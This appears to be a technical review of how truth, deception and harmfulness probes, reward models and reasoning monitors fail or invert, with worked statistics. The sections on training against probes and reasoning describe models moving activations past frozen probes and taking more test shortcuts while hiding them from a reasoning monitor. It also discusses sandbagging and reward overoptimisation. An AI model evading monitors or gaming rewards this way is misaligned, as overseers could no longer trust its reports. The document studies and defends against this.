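One might explain which probes transfer by comparing their directions, usually with cosine similarity, which is 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine similarity weights all directions equally, although activations vary a great deal along a few and hardly at all along thousands of others.

Ying and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For a probe with weights *w*ₐ from the original data and a probe with weights *w*ᵦ trained on the new data, it is

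cosine = *w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / ( √(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ) × √(*w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new data, with both classes included. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The measure is therefore just the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the new data.

Ordinary cosine similarity and the Mahalanobis version can have opposite signs. Suppose the new data vary along two independent directions, with a variance of 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. If one probe has weights of 1 and 3 and the other has weights of −1 and 3, their ordinary cosine similarity is 0.8, which suggests that they agree. But the second weight has almost no effect on the scores, so the Mahalanobis version is −0.998.

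Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis version of cosine similarity predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect straight-line fit), compared with 0.56 for the ordinary version. Ordinary cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs, including some where the probe transferred with an AUROC of 0.99. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis version and at most 0.553 for the ordinary one.

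The sign of the Mahalanobis version also shows which side of chance a probe will fall on, at least under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier. Let *D* be the gap between the class averages in the new data and *S* the covariance matrix within each class. If the two classes are equally common, the overall covariance is Σ = *S* + ¼*DD*ᵀ. The best linear probe for the new data is *w*ᵦ = *S*⁻¹*D*, and multiplying by Σ gives

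Σ*w*ᵦ = (1 + ¼*D*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*D*) *D*

The numerator of the cosine is therefore *w*ₐ·*D* times a positive number, so the cosine has the same sign as *w*ₐ·*D*. By the earlier formula for AUROC, a positive cosine means an AUROC above 0.5, and a negative cosine means an inverted probe, with an AUROC below 0.5.

The same assumptions explain why the relationship looks linear. If the probe trained on the new data is almost perfect and the cosine is *k*, the old probe's AUROC is approximately Φ( √2 *k* / √(1 − *k*²) ). Cosines of −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 then give AUROCs of 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 and 0.97, which lie close to a line. An AUROC of 0.28 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.38.

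However, the measure can't predict an inversion on a threat that nobody has seen, because it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of that threat. Anyone who has those examples can test the old probe on them directly. The measure is more useful for explaining why a transfer failed than for predicting the failure.

### Correct, or only convinced?

A model usually believes its correct answers are correct, so a probe trained to recognise correct answers might instead learn to recognise answers the model believes are correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered questions about mathematics and film actors, and Lu recorded the activation at the end of each answer. In a separate step, each model saw its answers again and judged whether they were correct.

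Lu trained ordinary mass-mean probes on correct and incorrect answers in one of two subjects, then tested them in the other on conflicts, which are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the wrong answers higher than the correct ones, with AUROCs for correctness between 0.126 and 0.433.

Lu's explanation has the same form as the one for negation. In these conflicts, the difference between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers is proportional to |*t*|² − |*c*|², where *t* is now the effect of correctness on the activations and *c* is the effect of the model's judgement. Lu then tried to separate the two effects by using two directions. The first compares correct with incorrect answers, giving equal weight to those the model endorsed and those it rejected. The second compares endorsed with rejected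 answers, giving equal weight to correct and incorrect ones. The table shows how well each direction predicted its own label on conflicts in the other subject.

| Model | Correctness, maths to films | Self-judgement, maths to films | Correctness, films to maths | Self-judgement, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.368 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.222 | 0.823 | 0.434 | 0.572 |
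| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.286 | 0.708 | 0.215 | 0.781 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.167 | 0.928 | 0.441 | 0.776 |

All eight AUROCs for correctness are below 0.5, and seven of their 95% intervals exclude 0.5. Lu found a similar pattern when testing the same directions on two general-knowledge benchmarks. Even within one subject, the correctness direction was above chance in only one of eight tests, so new subject matter isn't the main cause. If the correctness and self-judgement directions overlap, a probe for correctness also responds to self-judgement, which shifts its scores toward the wrong answer when the two conflict.

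These figures describe a selected group of answers. Lu kept only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and only judgements it made with high confidence. Within the conflicts, the model rejects every correct answer and accepts every incorrect one, so a probe that follows the model's self-judgement will score incorrect answers higher than correct ones. The same probe could still have an AUROC well above 0.5 over all answers, because most of them are not conflicts.

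Whether this is a fault depends on the probe's purpose. A probe used to catch a model's mistakes would label as true the ones the model is most confident in. But a lie is a statement the speaker considers false, so a lie detector should follow the model's own judgement when that differs from the facts.

### Probes that get worse without reversing

Other changes in the data weaken probes but leave them above chance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions, then changed one thing at a time. Rewriting textbook prose as patients' questions, clinical notes or casual messages lowered AUROC by about 0.10 on average. Switching to other medical specialties lowered it by about 0.03, and switching to two other collections of exam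 questions lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. The probe did about as well as using the model's probability of saying "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct, which fits Lu's finding that such probes largely follow the model's own judgement.

Deception probes weaken in a similar way. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B using role-play scenarios that invite deception. Its AUROCs were 0.706 and 0.874 on two sets of responses about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly.

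The activations contained much more information than this probe used. Yoo and Skapars reduced them to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Probes trained on the test scenarios using only those components had AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95. Training on the role-play data had given the original probe a direction that did not transfer well.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, the detectors that used activations or word probabilities became much less accurate. Only a language model that read the written reasoning stayed accurate, averaging 82% over lies and honest answers. That figure is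 somewhat inflated, because Cooney had also used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. These results show that success on prompted lies may not carry over to trained ones, but they don't show that any detector ranked lies below honest answers.

### Is there a general truth direction?

One interpretation is that models have no general representation of truth, only separate ones for different kinds of statement. Probes for different tasks often have nearly perpendicular directions, and many fail on tasks they weren't trained on. The other interpretation is that a general truth direction exists, but probes trained on narrow data miss it because a correlated feature, such as association or expectation, separates that data just as well.

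Ying and colleagues argue that the same model contains general truth directions, directions specific to one kind of truth, and intermediate ones that work for some kinds and not others. They found several directions that worked for every dataset. After removing those from the activations, they found others that worked for one dataset and were close to chance on the rest.

Ying and colleagues' probe trained on all datasets together is good evidence against the claim that no single direction can work everywhere, but weaker evidence for a shared representation of truth. If each kind of lie had its own direction, at right angles to all the others, adding together the directions for the kinds in the training data would give a probe that worked on all of them, even though they had nothing in common. That probe would fail on any new kind. Ying and colleagues tested their combined probe only on new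 examples of familiar kinds, which can't rule this out. They acknowledge that general directions may be such mixtures and warn that new kinds of deception could evade even broadly trained probes.

They also changed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each direction. Most of the specialised directions made the model favour correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction made it favour wrong ones. This fits the idea of a mixture, but the effects were small, and factual questions suit directions learned from facts.

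Yoo and Skapars ran a different kind of test, in which they always trained their probe's weights on the role-play data alone. They searched for a subset of the 100 components that would make this probe transfer to the test scenarios, and found that 8 to 15 were enough to nearly match a probe trained on those scenarios. But the search used labelled examples from the test scenarios. Even if the role-play data had nothing in common with them, about half of the components would point the right way by chance, and the search could pick those out.

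Their other method avoids this problem. A language model looked at the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judged whether the component described a general feature of deception. Keeping the 19 components it rated highest raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading sets, without any labels from that set. This suggests that the two kinds of deception share something that ordinary training missed. On sandbagging, the AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.662.

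In one of their comparisons, the probe did invert. They chose the components that best separated sandbagging from honest performance, then trained the weights on role-play data as before. The probe scored below chance on sandbagging, so some of these components must point one way for role-play deception and the opposite way for sandbagging.

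## What happens to a detector when a model is trained to satisfy it?

A developer can use a detector's score as a training target. Reward models exist for this purpose, and researchers have begun to use probes in the same way. Training then reinforces anything that raises the score, including answers that the detector scores too highly. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

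### A curve with a peak

Measuring overoptimisation takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and check "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

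They optimised for the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Gao and colleagues defined a distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and found that these curves fitted the true (gold) reward well:

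best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

*R* is the average true reward minus the starting model's average, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant *a* reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and *b* reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it also fit data up to *n* = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

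Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is *a* − 2*bd*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/2*b*, where the reward is *a*²/4*b*. The reward returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1), where the reward is *bd*. The reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

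The table works through best-of-*n* with made-up constants, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25.

| Answers to pick from (*n*) | KL divergence | Distance *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

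Adding a KL divergence penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the true reward achieved at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimisation, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean the two methods have optimised equally.

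### Reversed between checkpoints, but not between ordinary answers

Suppose a developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during optimisation. The proxy's average score keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so for any two checkpoints past the peak, the proxy gives the later one a higher score even though it is worse. In the table, the best of 60,000 answers gets a higher proxy score than the best of 147, although its true reward is a third lower. On a test made up only of such pairs of checkpoints, the proxy would be wrong every time.

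Optimisation changes the answers the proxy has to score but leaves its weights fixed. Its accuracy on any fixed set of answers therefore stays the same, so a below-chance AUROC on the optimised answers wouldn't mean that its AUROC on ordinary answers is also below 0.5.

An excellent reward model can still lead to terrible answers. Suppose that the true quality of 999 in 1,000 answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model scores these answers perfectly. The remaining answer is an exploit with a true quality of −3, but the reward model scores it above every ordinary answer. Given two answers at random, the reward model scores the better one higher 99.8% of the time.

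| Answers to pick from | Chance that the pick is an exploit | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | −3.00 |

True quality rises, peaks and then falls far below where it started. The proxy ranks every exploit above every ordinary answer, the reverse of their true quality. Exploits are too rare at first to affect the proxy's overall accuracy, but optimisation makes them common. Gao and colleagues report average rewards, which don't show whether their proxies had a distinct group of exploits like this or many smaller errors.

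### When does true quality fall?

An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a peak. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then the expected true reward rises steadily with the proxy score, by a fraction

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

of each increase. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the score is real. Optimisation is less effective than it looks, but it never does harm.

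The measured curves do turn down, so something in this picture must be wrong for real reward models. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length, as many reward models do. Training then makes answers longer, well past the point where extra length helps.

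Errors can also have heavy tails, meaning huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence without improving in true quality.

Suppose the proxy's error exceeds *t* with probability 1/*t*². Errors above 10,000 then occur in one answer in 100 million. Suppose training produces a model that gives such an answer 1% of the time and otherwise answers as before. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.13, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much likelier the rare answers have become. But the average error and the average proxy score both rise by about 100 or more. True quality hardly changes, because 99% of the answers come from the same distribution as before and the rest are about as good as ordinary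 ones. If the proxy score followed a bell curve, the same KL divergence could raise its average by at most about half a standard deviation.

With best-of-*n* and heavy-tailed independent errors, true quality rises at first, then falls back towards its starting level as the size of the error increasingly determines which answer is selected. But independent errors, however heavy-tailed, cannot push the proxy below chance on ordinary answers. When one answer is truly better than another, the proxy scores the worse one higher only if the difference between their errors favours it and exceeds the difference in quality. Since the difference between two independent errors is equally likely to favour either answer, this happens at most half the time. An AUROC below 0.5 on ordinary answers therefore requires errors that tend to favour bad answers.

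Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan studied a more general case, in which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r* on the starting model's answers. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on those answers, then

proxy = *r* × true reward + √(1 − *r*²) × error

where the error is uncorrelated with the true reward. This holds only for the starting model's answers, and training may favour answers in which the error is large and the true reward is low. How bad this can get depends on how far the model has moved, measured by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. To compute it, take how many times likelier each answer has become, square that number, average it over the starting model's answers and subtract 1. The change in average true reward is then guaranteed to satisfy

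true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²) ] / *r*

Suppose *r* is 0.8. If the rewards follow bell curves, the proxy then orders about 80% of pairs correctly. If training raises the proxy score by 2 and the χ² divergence is 9, the true reward has risen by at least 0.25. If the divergence is 16 instead, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have risen or fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is only 0.13 but the χ² divergence is about 10,000, so penalising the χ² divergence would discourage the model from making one-in-100-million answers common.

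### How much optimisation can the data support?

The curves from 2022 don't say how the best stopping point depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit that includes it. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain *M* comparisons, a fraction *p* of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, and the KL divergence is at most *K*, then

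true gain ≤ σ √( 2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*) )

The *K* in the formula limits how strongly a model can favour its best answers. The other term reflects how many answers the data cover. *M* comparisons include at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. As far as anyone can tell, the rest are no better than average, so a model trained on these data can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM* answers.

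With 300,000 comparisons and *p* = 0.001, the logarithm is about 6.4, so allowing a KL divergence above 6.4 can't raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only from 3.6 to 4.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the permitted KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward and fitted better than formulas in which reward grows linearly with the amount of data or with its square root.

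The new law describes the best achievable gain, so it levels off where the curves measured in 2022 turn down. It can be used to predict when further optimisation can't help, but not whether it will do harm. Both studies also use a reward model as the ground truth, so neither measures the gap between what human raters label as better and what people actually want.

Another way to support more optimisation is to collect new labels and train a new reward model during the process. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect for reinforcement learning. If *k* reward models in turn each cover an equal share of the distance, the true reward becomes

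*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d* + *b* log *k*)

The peak of this curve is *k* times as far out and *k* times as high, so using four reward models in turn would quadruple the best achievable reward. This assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same for each new reward model and that the distances add together. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they expect it to fail if *k* is too large.

### Frozen and refitted probes

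*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probes as the main training signal to make models less harmful or more honest. It compares frozen probes with probes that are repeatedly refitted as the model changes.

For harmfulness, they trained two models that readily answer harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the refusal direction, and the other was Mistral 7B, whose developers had never trained it to refuse. They fitted each probe to the model's activations on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. A positive score *z* means "harmful". At each step, the model answered some prompts, and training lowered the loss

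average over the answer's tokens of max(0, 1 + *z*)

which is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The researchers also added a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary instructions. In some experiments they used 16 probes at once and counted a token as harmful if any of them gave it a positive score.

With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful), their average harmfulness on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 for both models and every kind of probe. Training had moved the activations to the side the probe classifies as safe without changing the behaviour enough. A developer who checked only the frozen probe would have thought the training had completely succeeded.

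Refitting the probe after every update made the model substantially less harmful, with little loss of general ability. Presumably, each refitted probe detected the harm signal again after the activations had shifted, so the model could keep satisfying the probes only by giving less harmful answers.

However, a probe can penalise harmful answers without specifying what a good reply would be. At most 1% of the selected models' replies to harmful prompts were explicit refusals. More often, the models changed the subject, gave useless answers that looked helpful, or produced garbled text. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas that it called a "bomb dish".

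The honesty experiments tested whether Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one refitted linear probe, to 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes, and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes. The answers stayed coherent, and the model improved by challenging false premises or admitting things that the original model had concealed.

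### Did the frozen probe invert?

In the harmfulness results, the frozen probe's loss of zero means that every token scored −1 or lower, so a threshold at zero would flag no harmful answers. As with the zero recalls on jailbreaks, that could be a threshold failure, blindness or an inversion. The researchers report no AUROC for the frozen probe after training, so the results don't show which of these occurred.

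The model's representations reportedly rotated and shifted during training. A shift that moves all activations by the same amount lowers every score from the frozen probe equally, so the threshold fails but the ranking stays the same. A rotation changes the direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones, which affects the ranking.

If activations vary equally in every direction, the earlier AUROC formula implies that the frozen probe scores worse than chance only when the harm direction turns by more than 90 degrees. A probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.89 would fall to 0.73 after a turn of 60 degrees, 0.50 at 90 degrees, and 0.27 at 120 degrees. The researchers don't report the angle.

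The loss also stops rewarding lower scores once a token reaches −1. Harmful answers could therefore end up just below −1, while many harmless ones score even lower. A training target that kept rewarding lower scores would be more likely to push harmful answers below harmless ones.

### Does a new probe still work?

Even if the old probe is useless, the model's activations may still contain the information it used to detect. The researchers checked this by fitting new linear probes to the models they had trained with refitted probes. The table gives the AUROCs at the best layer.

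| | Mistral 7B, harmfulness | Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | Qwen3-14B, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training against one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training against 16 non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The new probes work almost as well as probes on the original models. The researchers report that new probes could also still detect harmfulness after a model was trained against frozen probes. Training had therefore moved the signal away from the frozen probes without removing it.

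These results bear on a dispute about whether developers should train against probes. Zvi Mowshowitz has called training against the tools used to inspect a model "the most forbidden technique", because the model may learn to defeat the tools instead of behaving better. Other experiments have shown that training can teach models to evade a detector. The results with frozen probes support this concern, but those with refitted probes suggest that it doesn't apply to every form of such training.

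The evidence that monitoring survives this training is still limited. The researchers tested the new probes on held-out examples from the same collections used to fit them. The results show that the trained models still represent harmful and harmless text differently, but a model might represent its own harmful answers in a less obvious way. Refitting also depends on correct labels. If a new kind of harm is missing from the labelled examples, refitting may not restore a probe's ability to detect it.

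### Training on written reasoning

Developers can also monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. For example, if the model writes that it plans to pass a programming test by hard-coding the expected outputs, a monitor can flag the shortcut even if the final code looks normal.

Training on a model's reasoning can make a monitor that reads that reasoning less useful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run was not part of any production model.

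| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model discussed shortcuts less but apparently took more of them. Google later hid the reasoning from the training process, and in a similar run the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although it comes from a single comparison.

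A monitor that flagged every run in which the reasoning mentioned a shortcut would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts at the start of training and 63.6% at the end. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.79. By the end of training, it would have scored worse than chance only if more than 63.6% of honest runs had mentioned shortcuts, which seems very unlikely. The monitor therefore probably still ranked shortcuts above honest runs from the same checkpoint, though less reliably than before.

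Comparing checkpoints by the detector's score makes the worse one look better, as it does with a reward model past its peak. Mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

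## Can a reversed detector be fixed by flipping its score?

Reversing a detector's scores fixes it only if it really does rank attacks below harmless items and the operator knows which inputs are affected. A mistake in the test can also produce an AUROC below 0.5, and reversing the scores then ruins a working detector or makes a useless one look good.

### Swapped labels

*Anomaly Detection* (2021) points out that AUROC doesn't depend on which class researchers call positive, as long as they negate the scores to match. If they swap the labels but don't negate the scores, an AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.05. In its definition of AUROC, *Antibody Foundational Model* (2025) lists labelling errors as a frequent cause of values below 0.5.

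*Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* (2026) covers detectors that look for fraud in networks without any labelled examples, and it includes a check on whether one detector's scores were really reversed. On Elliptic, a collection of Bitcoin transactions, Deep Isolation Forest had an AUROC of 0.221, where chance is 0.5. In a rerun, normal transactions had an average score of 0.335 and illicit ones 0.303, so the detector rated the illicit ones as less unusual. Swapped labels would also reverse these averages, but only 9.8% of the labelled transactions are marked illicit, as one would expect if the labels are the right way round.

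It also helps if the same code ranks other groups correctly, as it did in the audit of AI-generated images.

### How much could luck explain?

The AUROC of 0.22 that Luo and colleagues found for successful against failed jailbreaks comes from 27 successes and 73 failures. These form 27 × 73 = 1,971 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each prompt appears in dozens of them. A formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 allows for this. With *m* successes, *n* failures and an AUROC of *A*,

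variance = [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / *mn*

where *Q*₁ is the chance that two random successes both score higher than the same failure, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one success scores higher than two random failures. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.22 makes each of these chances about 0.100. The top of the fraction is then 0.172 + 26 × 0.0516 + 72 × 0.0516, or about 5.23. Dividing by 1,971 gives a variance of 0.00265 and a standard error of 0.051.

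The approximate 95% interval is therefore 0.12 to 0.32, slightly narrower than the published one. This result is very unlikely to be luck. Treating the 1,971 pairs as independent would have given a standard error of only 0.009.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Five hundred versions of one request may provide little more information than a handful of different requests would, in which case the calculated interval is much too narrow.

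Retraining a detector with a different random seed also helps check whether a reversed score came from one unlucky training run. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) tests 13 trained versions of a network that analyses photographs of skin lesions. The detector measures how far a photograph's internal features are from familiar ones, and should give larger distances to photographs from another collection. Its AUROC averaged 0.401, 0.408 and 0.393 under three training settings, with standard deviations below 0.03, so the inversion is mild but doesn't come from a single unlucky run. All the versions were tested on the same two collections, though, so the result might not hold for a third.

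### The worst of twelve families

Researchers who test a detector on many attack families tend to highlight the worst result. Even if the detector cannot tell attacks in any family from benign inputs, some AUROCs will fall below 0.5 by chance, and the lowest may look like the result of a reversed detector.

*A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009) measured the same effect in the opposite direction. In simulations on data with no signal, a classifier's true error rate was 50%, but the lowest error found across many settings averaged 38.4%.

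If a detector's score is unrelated to the label, its AUROC on *m* attacks and *n* harmless items has a standard error of √((*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)). With 30 attacks and 1,000 harmless items, the standard error is 0.054, and the AUROC has a 2.5% chance of falling below 0.395. If twelve families behave like independent tests, the chance that at least one AUROC falls below 0.395 is 26%, and the lowest of the twelve is about 0.41 on average.

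A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe it for tests that compare many features at once. The table shows how low an AUROC must be to count as an inversion at the usual 5% level, using 1,000 harmless items.

| Attacks in the family | One family tested | Worst of twelve families |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
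| 30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Adding more harmless items hardly changes these limits, because the uncertainty comes mostly from the small number of attacks. Researchers can also collect new attacks from the worst family and test the detector again. That second test needs no correction, because they chose the family before seeing the new results.

### A test that creates an inversion from nothing

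When data are scarce, researchers often use leave-one-out testing. They train on every item except one, test on that item, and repeat for every item. This can make a detector perform far worse than chance even if the data contain no signal.

Suppose a rule ignores the content of an item and predicts whichever label is more common in its training data. It is tested on each of five attacks and five harmless items in turn, with the other nine as training data. When the test item is an attack, the training data contain four attacks and five harmless items, so the rule predicts "harmless". When the test item is harmless, those counts are reversed and the rule predicts "attack". Its accuracy is therefore 0%. If the rule instead gives the share of attacks in its training data as a score, every attack gets 4/9 and every harmless item gets 5/9, so the AUROC is 0.

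*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) showed that this also affects ordinary classifiers. When they have little to learn from, many classifiers predict close to the average training label, and removing an item from the training data always shifts that average away from the item's label. On random data, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose predictions stay less close to the average label, both had 0.48.

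Reversing the logistic regression scores would turn 0.23 into 0.77, and reversing the ten-item rule would make it perfect. Both would perform at chance on new data, so anyone who flips an inverted score without checking how the test worked could mistake a useless detector for a good one.

Austin and colleagues propose also removing a random item with the opposite label to the test item from the training data. In the ten-item example, every training set then has four attacks and four harmless items. This brought logistic regression's AUROC back to about 0.5 on random data. On 49 public datasets, the median AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Ordinary leave-one-out testing had given an AUROC of 0 on several of these, but none fell below 0.4 with the correction.

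Another option, leave-pair-out testing, holds back one item from each class and compares only their two scores. In simulations with no signal, *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) found that leave-one-out testing gave AUROCs that were too low when the data had few features, but not when they had many.

The same problem can arise when researchers leave out whole datasets. Leaving out a dataset that contains only attacks lowers the share of attacks in the training data, and leaving out one that contains only harmless text raises it. Pooling the scores from the separately trained detectors could then push the overall AUROC down. Researchers can avoid this by comparing attacks with harmless items only when the same trained detector scored both.

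### Mixing unlike groups

Pooling text from different sources can also produce an inversion when scores depend on the source. Suppose a detector gives small talk an average score of 0 if it is harmless and 1 if it is an attack. For text from a security company, the averages are 3 and 4. Scores in each of the four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the AUROC within each source is 0.76.

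Suppose 90% of the attacks in a test come from small talk and 90% of the harmless items come from the security company. Most pairs then consist of a small-talk attack and a harmless security message, and the pooled AUROC is 0.21. If the researchers created this mixture by combining convenient datasets, the inversion is weak evidence of how well the detector recognises attacks. But an operator whose real traffic has the same mixture would face a real inversion, and could fix it by ranking the two sources separately.

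Pooling results across attack families can also hide changes. Tehabsim and colleagues' detector compares prompts with stored examples. They found that replacing those examples barely affected its overall AUROC but could greatly change how many attacks it caught in individual families.

### What a flip does to the other attacks

Suppose an inversion has passed all these checks, and the detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on a known attack family and 0.20 on a new one, both measured against the same harmless items. If the two families are equally common, the pooled AUROC is the average of their AUROCs.

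| Attacks | Original score | Reversed score |
|---|---|---|
| Known family | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| New family | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Both, equally common | 0.575 | 0.425 |

Flipping the score fixes the detector on the new attacks but makes it fail on the known ones. It raises the pooled AUROC only if the new family makes up more than 60% of attacks. Even then, attackers could go back to the old technique.

Flipping the score therefore helps only an operator who already knows which attack family an input belongs to. Harmless inputs don't belong to any attack family, and the detector has to score them too, so the operator needs some visible feature that divides all inputs, such as whether a text came from a user or from a document. If the detector is inverted only on documents, the operator can reverse its scores for documents and leave its other scores unchanged.

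*Log-Likelihood, Simpson’s Paradox, and the Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Kempton, Drobnyi and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors of AI-written text, which usually rely on the assumption that machine-written text is more predictable to a language model than human text. Text from GPT-5.4 was slightly more predictable on average, with a log-likelihood of −3.05 per token against −3.22 for human text. But the relationship reversed in some regions of the language model's internal space, and averaging over all regions weakened the signal.

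Their correction uses each token's position in that space to estimate how likely its score would be if a human had written the text and how likely if a machine had. It then adds up the logarithms of the ratios of these two likelihoods. The score's direction can therefore differ from one token to the next. The table shows the AUROCs for three scores before and after the correction.

| Score | Text from | Before | After |
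|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.468 | 0.781 |
| Log-rank | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (peer reviews) | 0.479 | 0.910 |
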